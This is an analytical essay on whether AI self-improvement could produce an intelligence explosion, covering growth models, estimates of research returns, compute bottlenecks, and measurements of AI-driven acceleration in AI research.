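A loop might behave like this if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learned a little from each other's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 discussion because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world. It needs a rather precise balance, because *A* × (log *A*)² produces a singularity, while duplicated effort could easily slow growth below this form. But super-exponential growth without a singularity becomes much more likely once a model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

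Singular growth can also be slow for most of its course. If *f*(*A*) is *e*^*A* and *A* starts at 0, then *A* reaches only about 7 after 99.9% of the time to the singularity.

### The limits of measurement

Researchers cannot prove or rule out singular growth by measuring growth over a finite range, because whether the integral converges depends on how *f*(*A*) behaves as *A* goes to infinity. Suppose they find that the speed of progress is proportional to *A*^1.3 from *A* = 1 to *A* = 1,000. *A* will still never become infinite if growth is exponential beyond 1,000. In another case, they might measure exponential growth up to 1,000, but *A* would still become infinite in finite time if the speed of progress were proportional to *A*^1.3 after that.

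Extrapolating from growth of the form *A* log *A* could easily go wrong. Near *A* = 1,000 it closely resembles a power law with an exponent of 1.14, but by a million the exponent has fallen to 1.07. Someone who measured the first exponent and assumed it would stay the same would predict a singularity that never happens. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives another example, in which monthly growth is 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on. *A* is still finite on every date if this pattern continues, although the growth looks explosive.

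Measurements of *r* are still useful evidence. A value above 1 makes a runaway more likely, especially if *r* isn't falling. As Forethought points out, *r* must fall eventually, because software on a fixed set of chips presumably has some physical limit beyond which research can't improve it. But the time *A* takes to grow a thousandfold depends only on *f*(*A*) over that range. Forecasting that time requires much less extrapolation than a claim about infinite growth, and is more useful for most practical purposes.

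### Improvements that arrive at random

The research equation gives a single date for the singularity, but real discoveries come at irregular intervals. Li and colleagues therefore replaced smooth progress with separate improvements arriving at random. Each one multiplies *A* by some factor, and when *r* is above 1, the average wait for the next improvement gets shorter as *A* rises. As in the research equation, *A* is certain to become infinite at a finite date if *r* is above 1 and never does otherwise.

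The date of the singularity becomes uncertain, by an amount that depends on the size of the improvements. The table uses the same illustrative λ and β and an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. Without randomness, the singularity would come after 16.7 months. The last three columns concern an observer trying to distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential growth.

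| Size of each improvement | Range for the singularity (5th to 95th percentile) | Improvements the observer needs | Average time until then | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5 to 17.9 months | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

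Short and long waits average out when progress consists of many small improvements, but if it consists of a few large ones, a single long wait near the start can delay everything. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. Their model keeps *r* constant, leaves out limits on computing power and data, and depends on the size of each improvement, which nobody has measured directly.

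As the singularity approaches, uncertainty about its date shrinks only in proportion to the time left. If each improvement is a doubling, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. A government that needed twelve months to prepare would have to start while the expected doubling time was at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of finishing in time. In the table's example, the expected doubling time is 4.5 months at the outset, so the government would already be too late to have that chance.

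Uncertainty about *r* affects the wait for a singularity more than random timing does. If *r* might be only slightly above 1, the singularity could be extremely far away, and these long waits make the average wait infinite even if *r* is certain to exceed 1. The median is more informative. Li and colleagues tried a spread of values for *r*, with 90% between about 0.7 and 2.1. When *r* exceeded 1, the median wait without random timing was 17 months, but 15% of waits were longer than five years and 7% longer than ten.

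The detection figures in the table are close to a best case. The observer sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the initial rate, and knows how much each improvement would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. The observer must then decide whether it is accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If each improvement is a doubling, the decision takes nine doublings, by which time *A* has risen 512-fold and the singularity is on average less than two months away. Small improvements give much earlier warning because there are more of them to count.

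Real observers would see model releases and benchmark scores, not every improvement, and they would not know how much acceleration to expect. Without knowing that, no fixed number of improvements is enough to detect every *r* above 1, because growth with *r* barely above 1 looks almost the same as steady exponential growth.

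## Whether an intelligence explosion needs unbounded growth

Writers use "intelligence explosion" to mean infinite capability on a particular date, growth that keeps accelerating, a sudden jump in the pace of research, or a rise that ends far above human ability. An argument that AI progress must level off rules out infinite capability, but the other claims may still be true.

### Four claims under one name

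In the strictest sense Chalmers gives "singularity", speed and intelligence both go to infinity. In his example, each machine designs a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first design takes two years, the next one year, and the one after that six months, so infinitely many generations fit into four years.

For a singularity, in which capability becomes infinite by some finite date, capability has to diverge and the rounds of improvement have to shrink towards zero length. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains why the rounds have to shrink. If they can't get shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit into any period, and since each adds a finite amount, capability stays finite on every date, however large the gains. Rounds that shrink too slowly also prevent a singularity. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, for example, the total time grows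 without limit. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, all the rounds fit into about 101 years, and a gain of only 1/*n* per round is then enough to make capability infinite. The paper considers it highly unlikely that anyone could make rounds arbitrarily short.

Hardly anyone predicts literal infinity. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern knows of only one author who does, the physicist Frank Tipler. Tipler's calculations require a closed universe, but ours seems to be flat and expanding.

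A more common claim is that growth will accelerate. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against a version in which AI's general intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. Intelligence would diverge if its percentage growth rate rose forever, but the hypothesis requires fast growth only until AI is, say, a thousand times more intelligent than people. Growth could then level off. Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. If the model stopped holding in the last few days, the thousandfold rise would still have happened.

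Thorstad worries that such models fail much earlier. A 1960 model extrapolated world population growth and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations instead expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

A one-off speed-up does not require progress to keep accelerating or to diverge to infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a scenario in which AI makes research ten times faster, so that a decade of human-only progress happens every year. The curve of progress over time keeps its shape, and if it would have levelled off without AI, it levels off sooner.

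However, a tenfold pace is hard to sustain when ideas get harder to find. Suppose research labour grows by 4% a year, technology has settled into steady growth, and AI suddenly multiplies research labour by ten. In the research equation with λ = 1, the first year then brings 8.6 years of progress at the old pace, but the first five years bring only 29. Technology never gets more than 58 years ahead of where it would have been without AI.

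Finally, AI could rise to a limit far above human level. Chalmers defined AI++ as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Reaching AI++ doesn't require divergence, and he said explicitly that an intelligence explosion in his main sense doesn't either.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers's argument for AI++ needs only a finite number of rounds. He fixes a minimum step in intelligence and argues that each AI can build a successor at least one step above itself. Each round relies on the proportionality thesis, the idea that a more intelligent AI is a correspondingly better designer. If each step is a 10% increase and AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, the thesis has to hold for only 49 generations.

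The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can reach a limit. Chalmers later replied that his definition excludes increases below the minimum step. That is correct, but it leaves open whether each AI can build a successor that meets the definition. If gains shrink, at some point none can. Chalmers agreed that the thesis was the key issue and said he had no knockdown argument for it.

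His case against diminishing returns was that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. He suggested that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This is rather weak evidence, because it compares two people facing the same problem, whereas the thesis concerns successive designers facing harder and harder problems. Thorstad gives an example of how much harder problems can get. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, and by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. But a new drug doesn't make anyone better at discovering drugs, so we can't infer from this record whether better AI researchers would outpace the rising difficulty.

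A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied the argument for an intelligence explosion by defining a superteacher as someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, the parody went, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers thought the comparison deserved reflection. One reply is that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the brain limits what any pupil can learn. AI design may be different, but that has to be shown.

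The thesis could also be true without causing an explosion. *Why AI may not foom* interprets it as exponential growth and estimates the doubling time. Suppose an AI embodies 80 years of research and is as productive as all the world's AI researchers combined. It then adds one year of research per year, or a little over 1%, so its software takes more than half a century to double in quality. This growth is unbounded but too slow to be called an explosion. The result depends on measuring quality in years of research. If the software's efficiency had been doubling every year, the same AI would double it again in about a year.

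### Gwern's objections to Naam

Naam argued that if intelligence is hard enough to improve, a self-improving AI never reaches "escape velocity". Gwern called this a straw man, because neither Good nor the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who introduced the term "singularity", required intelligence to increase forever. Vinge described the singularity in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) as "a point where our old models must be discarded". Gwern compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway train, which escapes its driver's control without approaching the speed of light.

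Gwern is right about infinity, but Naam was responding to a claim that Vinge did make. The passage Naam quoted predicts that intelligent machines will create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", which means that progress accelerates. Under a square law, progress on fixed hardware doesn't accelerate. Naam also accepted that digital minds of human level would be "a big deal", but he wouldn't call their arrival a singularity, so part of the dispute is about what the word means.

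Gwern's point that an AI can copy itself is relevant to more than Naam's original 70% figure. Producing a world champion at Go takes 15 years of training and a search through millions of children, but a Go program can be copied to another computer. Gwern would be surprised if billions of human-level AIs made no great difference to the world. Copying doesn't raise the limit on any single AI's ability, though, and each copy needs hardware.

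Chalmers made a similar argument based on speed and numbers. Even if human minds were close to the best possible algorithms, he wrote, a system might do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. But if hundreds of copies shared that work, each would have to think about 160 million times as fast as a person. Reaching that speed from human speed takes 27 doublings, more than transistors per chip went through between 1972 and 2022. So this route to something close to AI++ depends on enormous progress in hardware.

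Naam's chart also holds computation fixed, and Gwern objected that an AI could acquire more. How much this helps depends on the difficulty law. In the reconstructed rule behind the chart, a thousand times more computation raises the ceiling from 4 to 4,000 under the square law and from 2.83 to 89 under the cube law. If difficulty is exponential, the ceiling rises from 3.15 to only about 11, so Naam's conclusion largely holds. *Why AI may not foom* suggests that an AI could spend half its effort earning money for hardware, and that four times the hardware might earn four times the money. This could work for a while, but an AI can't buy chips faster than factories make them.

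Gwern's last objection is that a small advantage can have large effects. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 476 Elo points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history. That gives it an expected score of 94% per game. If we treat this as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, an investor who beats the market by 1% a year can become extremely rich.

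These are competitions, where being slightly better can win the whole prize. But winning at chess doesn't make a program better at it, and a small lead over human researchers doesn't make the next AI easier to design. The objection shows that an AI only slightly better than people might become very powerful, but not that its intelligence would keep growing, unless it used its winnings to pay for more research.

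### How high the ceiling might be

Naam could answer most of this by arguing that the limit is only slightly above human level. Self-improvement would then only ever achieve a modest improvement on human researchers, and he would be right about what matters in practice.

His example doesn't show this, because it ends with an AI four times as intelligent as the whole team that built the first one. If the team has thousands of members, that AI is far more intelligent than any individual. An AI that started at the level of one good researcher and improved fourfold would add little to a large laboratory unless it could run in thousands of copies. How much the limit matters therefore depends on the starting point and the number of copies, as well as on the square law.

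Chalmers thought it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the highest possible intelligence. Gwern notes that humans have 86 billion neurons, about 113 times as many as a cat, and that they went to the moon even though each additional neuron probably brought a smaller benefit than the last. Neuron counts are a crude measure of intelligence, but the comparison suggests that diminishing returns can leave room for enormous changes.

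These arguments concern the limits of intelligence itself, but self-improvement could stop well before reaching those limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several reasons it might. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far below the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack information about some subjects, especially things people know but can't easily put into words. The initial AI might also have a flaw that its successors can't overcome.

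The ceiling from training data supports Naam's argument best. It could lie near human level without coincidence, because most of the data records what people already know. But AI can sometimes get past this ceiling by generating its own data. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo learned to predict human players' moves and was right about 55% of the time. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, generated its own data and played far better, though it predicted human moves only about 51% of the time. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and human knowledge may be much harder to surpass in subjects where nobody can easily check an answer.

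### Ten years of progress in one

Suppose human researchers double AI capability every two years, so ten years of their work multiplies it by 32. AI then takes over the research and completes one round of improvement a month. The first round doubles capability, and each later round brings five sixths as many doublings as the one before, following the reconstructed rule behind Naam's chart with a difficulty exponent of 1.2. The doublings add up to six, so capability levels off at 64 times its starting value.

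| Months since AI took over | Capability | Years people would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 15.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 32.7 | 10.1 |
| 12 | 40.1 | 10.7 |
| 24 | 60.7 | 11.8 |
| No time limit | 64 | 12.0 |

The first year brings more than ten years of progress, even though capability converges and its percentage growth falls every month. The second year brings only about 14 months' worth. Mathematically, there is no runaway, but that would probably do little to reassure a government living through the first year.

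The example depends on how long each round takes. If each round took a year, the same series would need ten years to pass 32, no faster than people managed without AI. The example also assumes that the AI starts fast, since its first doubling takes one month instead of 24.

### The choice of scale

These calculations treat capability as a number, and the choice of scale affects what counts as an explosion. As with chess ratings, the same progress can be exponential on one scale and linear on the logarithm of that scale. Chalmers acknowledged that any measure on which his argument works can almost certainly be rescaled into one on which it fails. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence, but those intuitions may be too imprecise for us to choose between a quantity and its logarithm.

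Whether growth accelerates can depend on the choice of measure. If a score is squared every year, its percentage growth rate keeps rising, but its logarithm doubles each year, which is steady exponential growth. Taking the logarithm does not remove a singularity, because if the score becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* extends this result to any two measures where neither can grow without limit unless the other does too.

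Other measures can reach infinity while ability stays limited. An AI that gets 90% of its tasks right makes a mistake about once every 10 tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right makes a mistake about once every 1,000. At 100%, the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite, but the AI may still be unable to do a harder kind of task.

METR's time horizon has a similar problem. It measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. An AI with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kind of task in the benchmark, however long, but it could still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Infinitely efficient software might not be good at everything either, because unlimited computation may not help much where no program can judge the quality of an answer.

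Chalmers suggested doing without a single measure of intelligence. His argument then needs one ability that drives the loop, such as programming, and another we care about, such as doing science. If a hundredfold improvement in science required a thousandfold improvement in programming, it would take 73 generations of 10% gains in programming instead of 49. If the two abilities were barely connected, programming could improve without limit and science might hardly benefit.

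### When r has to exceed 1

In the research equation, capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if *r* stays above 1 however high capability gets. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, growth accelerates only while *r* is above 1. While AI is still taking over from people, growth can also accelerate for a time with a lower *r*, because each round gets shorter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a plausible sequence in which this acceleration ends when rounds can't get any shorter. Progress then continues at a fast but steady exponential rate until capability approaches a ceiling.

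A burst of rapid progress, or a rise far above human level, requires enough room above human level and enough speed at the start, but not *r* above 1. The table shows how fast the start must be for a 32-fold gain in one year. At the human pace in the earlier example, that gain would take ten years. The table assumes λ = 1 and no ceiling within the range shown.

| *r* | Longest possible first doubling for a 32-fold gain in a year | Time to a 1,024-fold gain from the same start |
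|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 104 days | 1.4 years |
| 1 | 73 days | 2 years |
| 0.7 | 37 days | 5.4 years |
| 0.5 | 12 days | 33 years |

A fast start can make up for a low *r* over a few doublings, but much less over many. Under Naam's square law, where *r* is 0.5, an AI that doubled its capability in the first 12 days would still make ten years of progress in a year. If the first doubling took a year, the same gain would take 31 years. Naam would then be right that there was no explosion, even though capability could grow without limit.

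## Whether software can accelerate itself on fixed hardware

Once AI does all the research, software progress on a fixed stock of chips speeds up if *r* exceeds 1, so a runaway doesn't need Moore's Law. If *r* is below 1, software progress eventually slows unless AI gets better chips or more of them. One 2025 estimate put *r* for AI software between 1 and 4, but it didn't account for the chips that researchers need for experiments, which may determine whether software can accelerate itself on fixed hardware.

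### Estimating r from past progress

When research effort grows steadily, technology grows *r* times as fast, so dividing technology's growth rate by that of research effort gives an estimate of *r*. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this for Forethought in March 2025. They measured software progress by how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls. For example, running the best image recognition algorithms took one-eighteenth as much computing power in 2017 as in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months.

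Efficiency improved faster in other areas. Training efficiency doubled about every four to six months in language translation and every four months in Go. For large language models, it doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, although cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain some of that. Eth and Davidson gave language models the most weight and estimated that efficiency doubles about every six months for both training and running models.

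They measured research effort by the number of human researchers. If efficiency doubles every six months, *r* exceeds 1 as long as research effort takes longer than six months to double. They concluded that it probably does. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have recently grown about 2.4-fold a year, doubling about every 9.5 months. Dividing that by six months gives an *r* of 1.6. With the eight-month doubling time for efficiency, *r* would be 1.2, and with the four-month one it would be 2.4.

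Software progress includes new capabilities as well as efficiency. Eth and Davidson thought that new capabilities might matter more, but they had no good way to measure them. Most of their data also concerned the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. Both omissions could make the estimate of *r* too low. As a reason it might instead be too high, they cited an analysis of algorithms in general, which found that nearly half of the classes studied had seen almost no efficiency gains on large problems for decades. If AI moved to a very different kind of algorithm, past progress with neural networks might be a poor guide.

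Most other estimates are lower than the middle of Eth and Davidson's range. Tadepalli (2026) compared several of them with his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Those he compared include estimates from a second Forethought paper, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), and from Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025).

| Estimate | *r* | Main data |
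|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | 1 to 4 | several areas of AI |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | language models and computer vision |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Davidson and Houlden's range covers both slowing and accelerating progress. If λ is 1, an *r* of 0.4 means that each doubling of efficiency takes 2.8 times as long as the one before, while an *r* of 3.6 means that each takes 39% less time.

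### Researchers waiting for experiments

Researchers in AI test most of their ideas by training or running models, which takes computing power. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week, and each idea takes one researcher a week and one experiment. In this extreme case of a compute bottleneck, adding 900 automated researchers would not speed up the laboratory's research, because it could still test only 100 ideas a week.

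In practice, the extra researchers could use the wait to study earlier results, drop weak ideas before testing them, or design experiments that need fewer chips. The laboratory would still run 100 experiments a week, but they would be better.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily labour can replace computing power in this way. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher. When σ is 0, the two only work in fixed proportions, as in the first version of the example. A higher σ means that one can replace the other more easily.

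The table shows how much research a laboratory gets done, compared with today, if it adds labour but no chips. It uses the standard formula with a constant σ, on the assumption that labour and computing power are equally important at the start.

| σ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour | Most that labour alone can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
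| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when software can accelerate its own improvement on fixed chips. If a 1% rise in labour raises research output by *s*%, growth speeds up as long as *s* × *r* is above 1.

If σ is above 1, *s* approaches 1 as AI labour becomes abundant, so *r* has to exceed the usual threshold of 1. If σ is 1, *s* is constant. When labour and computing power are equally important, *s* is a half and *r* has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, *s* falls towards zero as AI labour grows, and the acceleration eventually stops however high *r* is.

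If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves (β below 0). But then a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu call "fairly implausible".

Progress can still speed up greatly when σ is below 1. At 0.9, a thousand times more labour makes research 17 times faster, and the limit, however much labour is added, is 512 times. At 0.5, the limit is only twice as fast. Whether σ is above or below 1 determines whether growth can accelerate forever, but for the next few years the difference between 0.5 and 0.9 probably matters more than that between 0.9 and 1.1.

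Computing power also affects how to interpret estimates of *r*. Laboratories were adding chips as well as people during past software progress, so dividing that progress by workforce growth alone credits labour with gains that came partly from chips. Suppose σ is 1, labour and computing power are equally important, staff grows 2.4-fold a year and computing power for research grows fourfold. Research effort then grows about 3.1-fold a year. If efficiency doubles every six months, *r* is 1.2, compared with 1.6 when only staff is counted. On fixed chips only half of the 1.2 counts, because *s* is a half. The result is about 0.6, which is below the threshold of 1 and implies that software progress would slow down, whereas 1.6 implied that it would accelerate.

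### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices AI companies made as prices changed. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI (2016 to 2024), DeepMind (2014 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and DeepSeek (2023 and 2024). For each year they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the rental price of computing power and how much of it the company used for research. If companies bought much more computing power per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages, σ is high.

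In the first version of the model, research effort depends on labour and raw computing power. The estimated σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean that labour can easily replace chips and the bottleneck hardly matters.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the most advanced models, so each experiment takes more computing power as those models grow. It measures how many of these near-frontier experiments a company can run by dividing its research computing power by the computing power it uses to train its main models. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is close to 0, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

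The same records can support both conclusions. Suppose, for example, that over some years wages double, computation becomes ten times cheaper, the staff grows tenfold, and training and research each use 1,000 times more computation.

In the first version, labour has become 20 times more expensive relative to computation, and the company uses 100 times more computation per researcher. Computation per researcher has risen by more than the relative price of labour, and σ is about 1.5. In the second version, a near-frontier experiment needs 1,000 times more computation at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times more, or 50 times more relative to wages. The company can run the same number of experiments as before, so each researcher gets a tenth as many. This cut is modest compared with the 50-fold rise in relative price, and σ is about 0.6.

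Neither version deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first, but they point out that accounting for the size of frontier models completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right input.

The second version depends heavily on a guess about research spending. According to the one press report Whitfill and Wu had, OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the estimate of σ reflects only changes in staff numbers. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

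Forethought expected better algorithms to relieve the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of today's quality. Whitfill and Wu's second version implies that this may not help, because an AI company will also use the better algorithms to train a better main model, and an experiment close to the new frontier takes as many chips as one close to the old frontier did. So the disagreement is about whether researchers can keep learning from models that fall further and further behind the best ones.

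If researchers can predict the behaviour of a frontier model from trials a thousandth of its size, they can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. A constant multiplier doesn't change the condition for an explosion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting large models from small ones, the multiplier would rise, and the number of useful experiments would grow even on fixed chips. Human researchers already make such predictions to some extent. How much better AI could become at making them is perhaps the most important unknown about the bottleneck.

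The second obstacle Eth and Davidson considered is that training each new model can take months. A company can use efficiency gains to shorten training, but it can't also use those same gains to improve the model. With a fourfold gain, for example, it could double the effective computation that goes into a model and still finish in half the time. Splitting the gains this way would slow an explosion but not necessarily prevent one.

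### Efficiency and capability

Estimates of *r* usually treat software as a single quantity, so that enough copies of a weak AI researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, considers this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

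He therefore divides software progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work it does per chip on those tasks. He finds that runaway progress on fixed chips requires both to improve fast enough, and that neither can make up for the other.

Efficiency alone fails because people still have to do some of the tasks, as in Aghion and colleagues' argument. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and AI can do half of the tasks instantly. With Tadepalli's value for how far research can shift from one kind of task to another, the laboratory would get at most about six times as much done as the researchers would alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times.

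If AI becomes more capable but no more efficient, the laboratory's chips limit how much research it can do. If the laboratory has 100 human researchers and its chips can do the work of 1,000 more, the total can never exceed 1,100 researchers' worth, however many tasks AI learns to do, because the same chips have to cover them all.

Each part has its own returns parameter, and both have to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed result falls. The most relevant estimate uses the cost of running a model that reaches a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After correcting for cheaper hardware, this measure of efficiency rose 3.2-fold a year. Combining all four estimates gives an efficiency gain of 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of these two rates, measured in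 doublings, is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

He measured capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributed 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He used the time people take to complete the tasks in METR's test to estimate what share of research tasks a longer horizon automates. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. His estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

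The 60% figure is poorly supported, because METR chose its tasks for testing AI systems and they may not resemble the work of a laboratory, which includes many projects that last for months. At the low end of the values Tadepalli considered, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work. Still, capability returns were above 1 in 85% of his simulations, so efficiency looks like the more serious constraint.

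Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges he chose. The outcome depended heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

Estimates of that rate differ more than tenfold. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older neural networks with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on how much computing power a company uses. The remaining factor of 2.6 was independent of scale and amounts to about 9% a year. Using that figure alone would put efficiency returns at 0.1.

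This low figure matters especially for fixed hardware, because part of the efficiency gain that researchers measured in the past came from using new algorithms at ever larger scales. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would lose that part, so estimates based on total past progress are probably too optimistic. But the laboratory might still find algorithms that work much better at its present scale, so 0.1 is probably too pessimistic.

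Tadepalli also leaves out computing power for experiments, and the compute bottleneck could stop the acceleration even if both of his conditions held. Two other omissions could make his model underestimate the acceleration. It excludes full automation of research, and if AI became much better than any person at choosing what to work on, the model would count that only as higher efficiency.

### Naam's estimate

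Ramez Naam returned to the subject in September 2026 in a guest article on the blog Noahpinion. He now accepted that AI was helping to improve itself, and he expected progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But he estimated that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

In the notation used above, a loop sustains itself when *s* × *r* equals 1. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, as Naam claims, then *s* × *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, though he did not make this calculation himself.

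The number could be this low for two reasons. AI may still contribute little to research. If *r* is 1.2, as Davidson and Houlden estimated, the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak when 10% more AI labour raises research output by only about 1% to 2%. That gap would close as AI took over more of the work. Alternatively, *r* itself may be close to Gundlach's pessimistic figure, in which case even full automation wouldn't be enough.

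Much of Naam's evidence concerns the first possibility. Naam cited data published by OpenAI on how often its models completed the company's own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded without human help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas benchmarks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, could do so on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. Naam also cited Anthropic data in which Claude models collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks but completed none autonomously.

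A gap of this size doesn't by itself weaken the feedback loop. Tadepalli's calculation depends on how fast the time horizon grows, so it would give the same result if horizons on real research were 16 times shorter but doubled just as often. An optimist should worry more that, in Naam's account, OpenAI's results in July were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year. If the horizon on real tasks isn't growing, capability returns are close to zero. But researchers may have given the models harder tasks as the models improved, and two tasks that take a person the same time can differ a lot in difficulty. Seven months of data from one company aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

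Naam acknowledged that he was not comparing like with like, that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, and that he might be doing the same. He also noted that the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, which includes a rapid software explosion, thought events that year were following it more closely than they had expected. Noah Smith, who runs the blog, was agnostic and thought Naam's case rested on many assumptions. He doubted that the answer mattered much in practice, since AI in 2040 would look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

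Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, also studied the strength of the loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). METR, which published Whitfill and Cunningham's note on the paper, says the paper is about whether feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Like Tadepalli, Cunningham and his colleagues separate capability from efficiency. Tadepalli says the main difference is that they focus on directly measuring how strongly one quantity responds to another, while he derives those responses from assumptions about research tasks. Their approach needs fewer assumptions, but his can make more use of existing historical data.

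### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct measurement of the loop so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the change was due to AI. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

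METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

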